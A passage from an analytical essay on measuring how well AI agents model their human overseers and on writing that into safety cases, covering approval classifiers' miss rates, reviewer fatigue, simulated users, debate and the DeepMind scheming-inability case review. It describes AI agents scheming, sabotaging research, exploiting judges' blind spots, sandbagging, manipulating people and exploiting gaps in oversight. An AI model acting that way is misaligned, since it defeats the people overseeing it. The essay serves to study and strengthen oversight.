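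100 × (1 − r·s)

The agent's model of its overseer determines r, and the human determines s.

| User | r (agent's model) | s (human) | Pass unasked | Pass review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and attentive | 95% | 90% | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| New and attentive | 80% | 90% | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Familiar and tired | 95% | 50% | 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| New and tired | 80% | 50% | 20 | 40 | 60 |

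The number of objectionable requests that pass review falls from 9.5 to 8 when the new attentive user arrives, because this user sees fewer of them. An assessor who audited only the approvals would think oversight had improved, even though almost twice as many harmful actions were getting through. The assessor therefore has to measure r and s separately.

### Comparing predictions with verdicts

The simplest test records what the agent predicts its user will decide and compares this with the user's actual decision. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, did this for personal data. They asked 205 people which data an AI assistant could share in imagined situations, then predicted the answers from each person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time overall, but only 66.9 percent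 when the person had no history. A history of one to four queries raised that accuracy by 10.8 percent. An assessor should therefore report results for new users separately, because an average over established users leaves out the period when predictions are least accurate.

Accuracy is also misleading when objections are rare. An office agent that predicted approval for all 10,000 actions would be right 99 percent of the time and would never ask the user. The assessor needs to know r instead, which is hard to measure because users don't say whether they approve of actions the agent doesn't ask about.

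One solution is to show the user a sample of those actions afterwards. But if the agent asks only about the objectionable actions it recognises, a random sample of 1,000 others would contain none of the five it missed for the familiar user about 59 percent of the time, and none of the twenty it missed for the new user about 12 percent of the time. Sampling mostly payments and external emails would find errors faster, but only the kinds the assessor expects.

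The verdicts can be wrong too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A better test compares the agent's predictions with verdicts that people give when they have time and can see what each action would do.

The check for missing features by Milli and colleagues, which compares a robot's own inferences with the orders it receives, is a prediction test that the robot runs on itself. It is a form of policy mixing, in which the robot sometimes obeys blindly and otherwise uses its own judgement, and blind obedience becomes rarer over time. The robot obeys its first B orders, and its score is

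matches between inferred and ordered actions / B

The robot starts to use its own judgement only if this score is above 1 − ε, for some small ε.

Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple check for a robot that weighs its initial beliefs as well as the orders. Their tests used ten orders, so the score is noisy. If nine matches are enough to pass, a robot that would match only 80 percent of orders in the long run passes 38 percent of the time.

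Carey objects that the robot's own categories can be wrong. Suppose it treats a better action and a worse one as the same action, and always carries out the worse one when it chooses for itself. Whenever the person orders the better action, the robot records a correct prediction. It passes the test with a perfect score, then takes the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, it will never obey a shutdown order again.

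An office agent could make this mistake if it treated "archive" and "delete" as the same action, "clear from inbox". It would correctly predict that its user clears old messages, but then delete messages the user would have archived. An assessor can catch the error by checking what happened to the messages instead of relying on the agent's labels.

### Choosing the substitutes

A second test replaces the overseer with someone who differs in a known way. Research on human oversight helps to identify realistic differences. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues add organisational factors such as the time available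 and clear responsibilities.

| What changes | Substitute user for the office agent | Figure most directly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Can refuse a payment but sees the request after the deadline | s |
| Knowledge | A temporary worker who doesn't know which clients are confidential | s |
| Self-control | Someone at the end of a long shift | s |
| Intention | A salesperson whose bonus depends on the deal | s |
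| Rules | A lawyer who may not reveal client names to suppliers | r |

The four conditions mainly concern s. An assessor who tested only these conditions would learn a lot about the human and little about the agent's model, so the test also needs substitutes who object to different things. A biased user can affect both figures. For instance, someone who overlooks baggage fees approves bad bookings and also gives the agent misleading evidence about what they want.

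Poor conditions for oversight are common. Faas and colleagues gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

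People also supervise in very different ways. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the autonomy that software developers give their agents varies much more between developers than between activities. This is a reason to test an agent with many people rather than on many tasks with only a few people.

### Simulated users and AI judges

Tests with many people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The same agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with real people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users.

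The simulators made the agent's job easier than people did, by giving more details at once and complaining less when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent of people's messages. Only 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small experiment, a prompt based on these findings made some features of a simulator more human but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

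Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that results also depend on which model simulates the user. Changing only that model moved an agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. They also recruited real users for 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, and its success rates with real and simulated users differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

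The errors went in both directions. The agent completed 30.8 percent of the hardest tasks with people but none with simulated users. Part of that difference may be chance, because the researchers classified the tasks using only five simulated runs each. The agent completed 39 percent of moderately difficult tasks with people, compared with 60 percent in simulation. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English but 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whom the agent served worst. A test with this simulator would therefore be least informative about them.

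AI judges can also react differently from human ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The debates covered unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not help.

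Most AI judges showed no comparable gain. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, though the drop could be due to chance. These models had less room to improve than people did, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, a developer who tested debate only on AI judges could easily have rejected a method that helps people.

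Adding more AI judges may not solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) shows that replacing an AI judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. Asking one judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. Ten simulated reviewers that run on the same model therefore provide much weaker evidence than ten independent people.

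A simulated overseer is most useful for finding failures. If an agent sends the client list to a supplier because a simulated user wrote "share the usual files", the weakness is real as long as a person might write that too. Simulators also make it easy to try rare situations and compare many versions of an agent. If the agent succeeds, however, Zhou and colleagues conclude only that it can handle that simulator. They recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with people than with simulators, the simulated result was not a good guide.

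### Classifiers that replace the user's approval

In some deployed coding agents, a model has already replaced the user for most approvals. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which documents this feature in Codex, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The same actions still need approval, but a second agent gives it. The safety argument then depends on that agent's error rate instead of the human's.

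OpenAI's figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has published its own results for Claude Code's auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested that mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| Reviewer and test | Source | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
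| Claude Code: 52 real cases of overreach | Anthropic | 17% |
| Claude Code: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Claude Code: 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% |
| Codex: synthetic cases of overreach | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% |
| Codex: synthetic attacks through planted instructions | Trębacz and colleagues | 0.7% |
| Claude Code: ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% |

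In the last test, the user's goal was clear, but the instructions didn't specify which files or systems the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent to the tasks used. More than a third of the relevant actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones.

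For a safety argument, changing how users give instructions has a large effect here. If a classifier reviewed everything the office agent did, it would miss 17 of the 100 objectionable actions at one rate and 81 at the other. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and in tests with Apollo Research its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, though deliberate attacks are a different problem from vague instructions.

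A classifier can still be better than the person it replaces. Of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers saw, the classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Its errors also reflect a design choice. The fast first stage alone misses 6.6 percent of overreach but blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Anthropic added a second stage that reconsiders each block, which reduced unnecessary blocks to 0.4 percent, and accepted a higher miss rate of 17 percent.

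Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approves 99.1 percent of the requests it gets, measured on requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what users would allow, but it doesn't show whether the approvals were wise. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that red-teamers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer checks only actions that leave a restricted area called the sandbox, so 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in their example had no review.

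### Repeating the measurement over time

A third test measures r and s again as people tire or come to trust the system. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, so a single early measurement would have overstated how well they did overall. An assessor can plant requests that look dangerous but do nothing, as Anthropic did. If a user stops about 90 of 100 planted requests, the estimate of s is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. But users who know that some requests are planted may read more carefully than usual, which would raise the estimate.

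Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a reviewer's fatigue could change the best policy for requesting review. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With C = 25, reliability is 50 percent after 50 requests and reaches the minimum after 65.

When the system sent all 125 difficult actions to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64 percent of the actions, that share fell to 42 percent because the reviewer was less tired. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among 50 routine ones. This worked 40 percent of the time when the system sent most routine actions for review, and never when it sent about a quarter of them.

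These results follow from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and the study involved no human reviewers. The curve probably overestimates how well reviewers perform at the start, since Anthropic's testers caught less than 20 percent, the curve's minimum, even early in a session. But the simulation suggests that a useful test would give people a long run of routine requests before the dangerous one.

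Other changes take weeks or months. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Convenience may explain this as well as trust does, but either way these users no longer review those commands, so a value of s from the first week no longer applies.

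Assessors can also look for signs of fading attention in ordinary records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people fail to spend longer on more complex actions. Another suggested check is whether the agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight. Many teams would have no data for these checks, because only 20 percent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions.

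Rotating reviewers can relieve fatigue, but it also gives the agent a user it doesn't know. In the office illustration, replacing the tired, familiar user with a rested, new one raises s from 50 to 90 percent and lowers r from 95 to 80 percent. The total falls from 52.5 to 28, so rotation helps here. Rotation would do harm if the agent recognised less than about 53 percent of what the new user objected to.

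### Overseers and situations nobody included

Designers can substitute only the kinds of overseer they think of. A random sample of real users partly solves this problem because it can include people no designer would have imagined. If 3 percent of users follow a rule the agent doesn't know about, a random sample of 20 users will include none of them 54 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 will include none 5 percent of the time. But the sample represents only the population it comes from, so a test with software engineers is weak evidence of how the same agent would do in a law firm.

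Problems can also come from combinations of an overseer's features. Five features with three levels each give 243 possible overseers, and an assessor who changes one feature at a time tests only 11 of them. An agent that recognises a test may behave unusually well with all 11.

Some situations are hard to foresee because users create them. While studying how people used Codex, OpenAI's researchers found a settings file with a standing rule that allowed the agent to launch Codex with its permission checks turned off. A test could vary that user's expertise, rules and attention and still not reveal that the agent had permission to bypass review altogether.

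## Writing the overseer model into a safety case

A rule that lets an agent skip its permission checks invalidates any safety argument that assumes the checks run, but an assessor can notice the conflict only if the argument states that assumption. Safety cases are meant to make such assumptions explicit. The regulator sets goals, and the operator has to argue that its system meets them. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, following the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces how other industries adopted them after their own accidents.

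Two prominent safety cases for AI discuss human overseers at length but leave much of the system's model of those overseers unstated.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the office agent asks before every payment its user would refuse." Evidence is a test result, a proof or other information that supports a claim. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough to establish the claim. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would invalidate one of these.

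*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for instance that the agent paid an invoice last month that its user had disputed. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as that the users in the test were language models. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the agent may have asked every engineer in the test about disputed payments, but that doesn't establish that it will ask a lawyer.

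*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes the arguments that connect these elements. Decomposition splits a claim into narrower ones and needs a side-claim that together they are enough to establish the original. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to support and needs a side-claim that the replacement captures what matters. Assumptions about overseers often enter through substitution. For example, an assessor who can't test whether users will refuse harmful requests tests paid volunteers instead, and the difference between the two groups goes unnoticed.

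The method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) combines a plain-language explanation of why a system is safe with a systematic search for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the case is incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that answering a defeater usually makes the case longer. Answering the doubt about lawyers, for example, would add a claim about lawyers and a test with some of them.

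### An accurate model and safe actions

Engineers of autonomous vehicles already write safety arguments about systems that act on an internal model. *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) splits the task into showing that the model represents the world accurately as the world changes, and then showing that the system's actions are safe given the model.

*Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (2023) makes a similar division for an aircraft that taxis by itself. The aircraft steers by its estimated position, x̂, but the safety requirement concerns its real position, x, so the engineers have to bound the difference. If the aircraft must stay at least 2 metres from the edge of the taxiway and its estimate can be off by up to 1 metre, its estimated distance from the edge must be at least 3 metres.

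An office agent can leave a margin too, by asking even when it thinks an objection is unlikely. Its model of the user can then be somewhat wrong without causing harm, provided that the extra questions don't wear the user out. But nobody can survey a user's potential objections the way an engineer can survey a taxiway.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models Are Central to AI Assurance*, are more pessimistic about the first half of the argument. On the view they set out, nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by machine learning, so safety has to come from guards and several layers of defence. This applies to any learned overseer model. Accuracy claims can still be useful, but each one needs a way to detect that it has failed and a safe fallback. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise makes safety conclusions conditional on assumptions that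 the system checks while it runs. When the evidence no longer supports an assumption, the system revises its model, gathers more information, defers or does nothing.

### The judges in the debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research and fears that the agent will sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate, and a model that simulates human judges decides who wins.

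The main claim is that the agent is honest enough not to cause unacceptable outcomes, where "honest" simply means that its answers are correct. Four claims support it:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could earn more by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
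4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim requires a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions do little damage. If sabotage takes Z separate bad actions and the agent takes n actions before the next reset, the expected number of bad actions, ε·n, has to stay well below Z. With an error rate of 1 percent and 1,000 actions, the company should expect ten bad actions, which is tolerable if sabotage takes a hundred but not if it takes five. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an office agent that can send out the client list, because one bad action is enough to do that harm (Z = 1).

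The claim about equilibrium depends on what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. A debater might deliberately avoid some winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. The company needs evidence that this isn't happening, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to get it. They suggest, among other ideas, training a separate model to predict how much reward the debaters are passing up. They also warn that exploration is much less useful if the reward is wrong. If the judges have a blind spot, an agent that explores thoroughly is more likely to find it.

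The safety case then depends on the judges. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, so Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic ones. They need two claims, that people's judgements have limited systematic error and that the simulated judge differs from those people only to a limited extent. If people are systematically wrong on 3 percent of questions and the simulation differs from them on another 2 percent, up to 5 percent of the rewards are wrong.

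Trial debates on mathematics could measure how often people err, but the result might not hold for questions whose answers nobody can check. Nobody knows how small the error has to be, either. The claim about the simulation could also be false, because the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. A simpler reason for doubt is that Carro and colleagues found that debates improved people's judgements but not those of most AI judges. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

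The agent's own model of the judges matters to all four claims.

| Claim | How the agent's model of the judges could break it | What the argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches an equilibrium | The agent predicts which arguments judges would reward and avoids them | Exploration guarantees, which nobody can yet provide |
| Answers are mostly correct | The agent learns the judges' systematic errors and wins with false answers | A limit on those errors |
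| The error rate stays low in use | The agent behaves differently when it expects no judgement | Judging every answer and continuing to train |
| Remaining errors do little harm | The agent makes its errors where judges can't catch them | Treating every error as if it had the worst possible result |

The second row has a gap because the limit on the judges' errors has to hold for the questions that actually reach them, and the debaters influence which questions those are. If judges are wrong about 2 percent of an ordinary sample, a debater that has learned which questions they get wrong can steer debates towards those questions. A trial with debaters that hadn't learned this would underestimate the error rate. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, which would help with biases someone has already identified. They don't think the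 overall argument is strong with current techniques, and present it as a way to find out which evidence is missing.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind argues in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to do so under ordinary oversight, and tests suggest that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

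DeepMind's definition of situational awareness includes knowing about oversight mechanisms and finding out which ones are active, so it largely describes an overseer model. DeepMind's safety argument depends on the system modelling its overseers poorly, whereas the safety guarantee in the off-switch game holds only if the machine models its overseer well. Some other arguments don't depend on the system's ignorance, because they assume it knows everything about its overseers.

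*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent review of the published argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but had little other contact with the reviewers. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then worked out how the system could cause harm, searched every step for defeaters and weighed the test results. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the case doesn't justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the natural bias of a case's authors.

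They found the main claim too vague to assess because it didn't define "severe harm", the system or its setting. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a research team or by all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Several defeaters remained open, including some that DeepMind had identified itself. The tests only weakly supported the broader claims about ability. For instance, nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file.

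The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody hid anything in either case. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the objection stands because CrowdStrike's update caused an estimated $2 billion of losses in the UK alone.

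One counter-case disputes the reliance on ordinary human oversight, on five grounds:

1. The case doesn't specify the oversight. It leaves out who reviews what, who can approve actions, how quickly people can intervene and how they would shut the system down.
2. It asserts that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm, but past disasters suggest otherwise.
3. AI systems differ from employees. They work faster and produce more than people can review, many copies can fail in the same way, and some of their skills may exceed the reviewers' understanding.
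4. Oversight in practice is likely to be weaker than the case assumes, because companies want speed and people come to trust the system.
5. Human oversight fails in predictable ways, through automation bias, fatigue, time pressure, manipulation and wrong ideas about what the agent can do.

The reviewers add that the oversight may be circular. If AI systems help write the monitors and logs that people use to oversee AI, those safeguards are no longer independent of the systems they check.

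Most of these doubts concern the overseers, or DeepMind's assumptions about them, and would apply even if Gemini had no model of its overseers. An agent that writes more code than anyone can read will get bad code through review whether or not it knows that people can't keep up. Manipulation is different because it works better the more accurately a system predicts how people will react. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection. The reviewers' concern that a system might deliberately do badly on tests also involves its model of its overseers, since it would have to recognise a test and expect to benefit from failing it.

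None of the claims in DeepMind's safety case covers whether Gemini understands what its overseers want. An agent that wrongly infers its user's consent is making a mistake rather than scheming, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the case was meant to cover mistakes. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or written it as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

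### Turning an assumption into a claim

A second paper by some of the same people, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), shows what can replace an assumption like DeepMind's. It describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and its safety team tries to build on DeepMind's case.

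The team drops the assumption it inherited, that oversight works as well on AI systems as on employees, because it has no number attached and no measurement could show it to be wrong. The team replaces it with a testable claim that RobotCorp's checks catch at least a share E of the harmful changes a specified adversary would make, without too many false alarms. The adversary writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the whole review process and can spread an attack over many changes. The claim therefore doesn't depend on reviewers outsmarting the agent, or on the agent being unaware of exactly how they work.

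A narrower claim is that two people review each safety-relevant change, that neither of them gave the agent its instructions, and that they first read the change without seeing the agent's explanation. To test this, the team plans to compare reviewers who see the explanation with reviewers who don't, and to check whether either group catches fewer faults as the session goes on. One defeater is that independent reviewers can still miss a well-hidden fault. Another is that the agent's description of a change may direct their attention even without its full explanation.

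The exercise produced no test results, and many defeaters stayed open. One was that long use of the agent may change employees' behaviour unpredictably. It was rated as high severity, with a comment that more evidence wouldn't solve it. Barrett and colleagues responded by revising the case to argue only for paying to develop the controls and gather the evidence, and no longer for deploying the agent.

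They also examined the simplifications in DeepMind's argument. A simplification can be false but "true enough" for a particular decision, and a safety case should explain why it is. None of the four simplifications they checked passed, including the assumption that human stealth is a fair measure of AI stealth. A safety case could apply the same check to the Boltzmann formula, which is false of real people. Whether the formula is true enough depends on whether the system in question meets the conditions that the known error bounds require.

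In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each doubt about a safety case. It includes who raised the doubt and why, the assumptions behind it, how serious it is, where it applies, what would prompt a review and what risk remains after any remedy. They drew these items from 46 papers and tried the cards in two case studies. One example challenges a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, on the grounds that the wind may be different higher up. The claim that "the user reads each request" needs a similar note that the user may not do so at the end of a long day.

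### A fragment for the office agent

The same approach, with invented figures, gives a small safety case for the office agent. Its top claim, C0, is that the agent will carry out at most 20 of every 100 reversible actions that a user would object to. The claim covers only this version of the agent and the staff of one office, over the next three months. A limit this high makes sense only for actions the user can undo, so irreversible ones, such as sending out the client list, would need a separate and much stricter claim.

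| | C1: wants | C2: knowledge | C3: responses | C4: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sub-claim** | The agent recognises what the user would object to | The agent's requests include the facts the user needs and lacks | The agent applies a "yes" only to what the user meant | The agent relies on approval only when the user is reading |
| **Evidence** | Users' verdicts on a sample of actions it didn't ask about | What users think a request will do, compared with what it does | Users' considered views on what they had approved | Planted requests late in long sessions |
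| **Defeater** | A new user has rules the agent doesn't know | Users take "archived" to mean "backed up" | Users no longer remember what they meant | Users know that some requests are planted |
| **Tolerated error, per 100** | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Monitoring signal** | Users undo more actions | Users withdraw approval after seeing the result | More actions rely on old approvals | Review time falls while approvals stay the same |
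| **Fallback** | Prepare drafts only | Work on a copy | Let each approval cover one action | Postpone anything that needs approval |

Each tolerated error is the number of objectionable actions, out of 100, that may go ahead for that reason. These add up to 20, the limit in C0. Because this is a decomposition, it needs a side-claim that objectionable actions go ahead only for these four reasons. A standing rule that turns off the permission checks would defeat the side-claim even if all four sub-claims were true.

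Every sub-claim compares the agent's model with a real person, so its evidence has to cover both. Writing the claims out shows where existing evidence already counts against them. C4 allows four failures in 100, but Anthropic's testers missed about 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands. An assessor with only this evidence would have to reject C4 and use its fallback from the first day.

### Failures with a common cause

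The total of 20 holds however the four kinds of failure are related, because adding the tolerated errors never underestimates how many actions get through. Multiplying them, as assessors are often tempted to do, is wrong when failures share a cause, as with a stop button that works only when the machine understands people.

Suppose the user can stop an objectionable action either when the agent asks or later, on reading the evening log. On 80 percent of days the user is alert and misses 5 percent of problems at each check. On the other days the user is exhausted and misses 80 percent at each. Averaged over all days, each check misses 20 percent, so multiplying gives 4 percent. The share that really gets past both is

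0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13 percent

Almost all of this comes from the exhausted days.

Exhaustion could also push C2, C3 and C4 over their limits together. A tired user misreads requests, approves out of habit and stops reading. The total of 20 is valid only if each error stays within its tolerance in actual use, so the evidence for all three has to include tired users. The fallbacks can also interact. Limiting each approval to one action protects C3 but produces more requests, which makes C4 harder to maintain.

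Software safeguards can also share causes of failure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a monitor and the planner it watches may use the same sensors or the same internal representation, and recommends stating every assumption of independence and testing what happens when information is degraded. In the RobotCorp case, the argument for code review requires that no two of its safeguards fail for the same reason, and Barrett and colleagues list this condition as an open defeater. If the coding agent helps write the checking tools, they may all miss the same faults and catch no more than one tool would.

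The debate safety case faces the same difficulty, since the company uses a research paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If each debate independently let a false paper through 10 percent of the time, a false paper would pass five debates once in 100,000 attempts. But it could pass all five if the judges have a blind spot for its error.

### Whether the detail creates false confidence

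A detailed safety case can make people feel safer than they are. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review highlighted how a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues support safety cases, but they report critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They also accept that industries have adopted safety cases largely because they seem sensible. Gohar and colleagues warn that poorly documented defeaters let people game an audit and project false confidence.

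The objection applies especially to claims about overseers. A tolerated error of "3 per 100" looks rigorous even if someone made it up, and a table with all four columns filled looks complete. The RobotCorp case was detailed but left out something important, the agent's possible influence on employees. Barrett and colleagues noticed the omission only when they compared the case with British government guidance on insider threats. They also point out that an AI system may help write the safety case, and that a polished document no longer proves that anyone understands the risks.

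Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases worsen people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a safety case is for. They think the objection fits many AI safety cases because these are written after development, to show that a finished model passes its tests. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made during development, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. They also criticise cases that attach evidence to a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. To cover a system's whole life, a safety case about an overseer model would include what training rewarded.

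Leaving out the detail wouldn't remove the assumptions. DeepMind's argument depended on ordinary oversight even if nobody put a number on it, and without a number no test could count against that assumption. In the RobotCorp exercise, the added detail lowered the team's confidence enough that it gave up its claim that the agent was ready to deploy. But that was only one exercise, with an imaginary company that had nothing to lose by waiting. A real company would need to decide beforehand who measures C4, what result counts as failure, and who then has the authority to revoke the agent's permissions.
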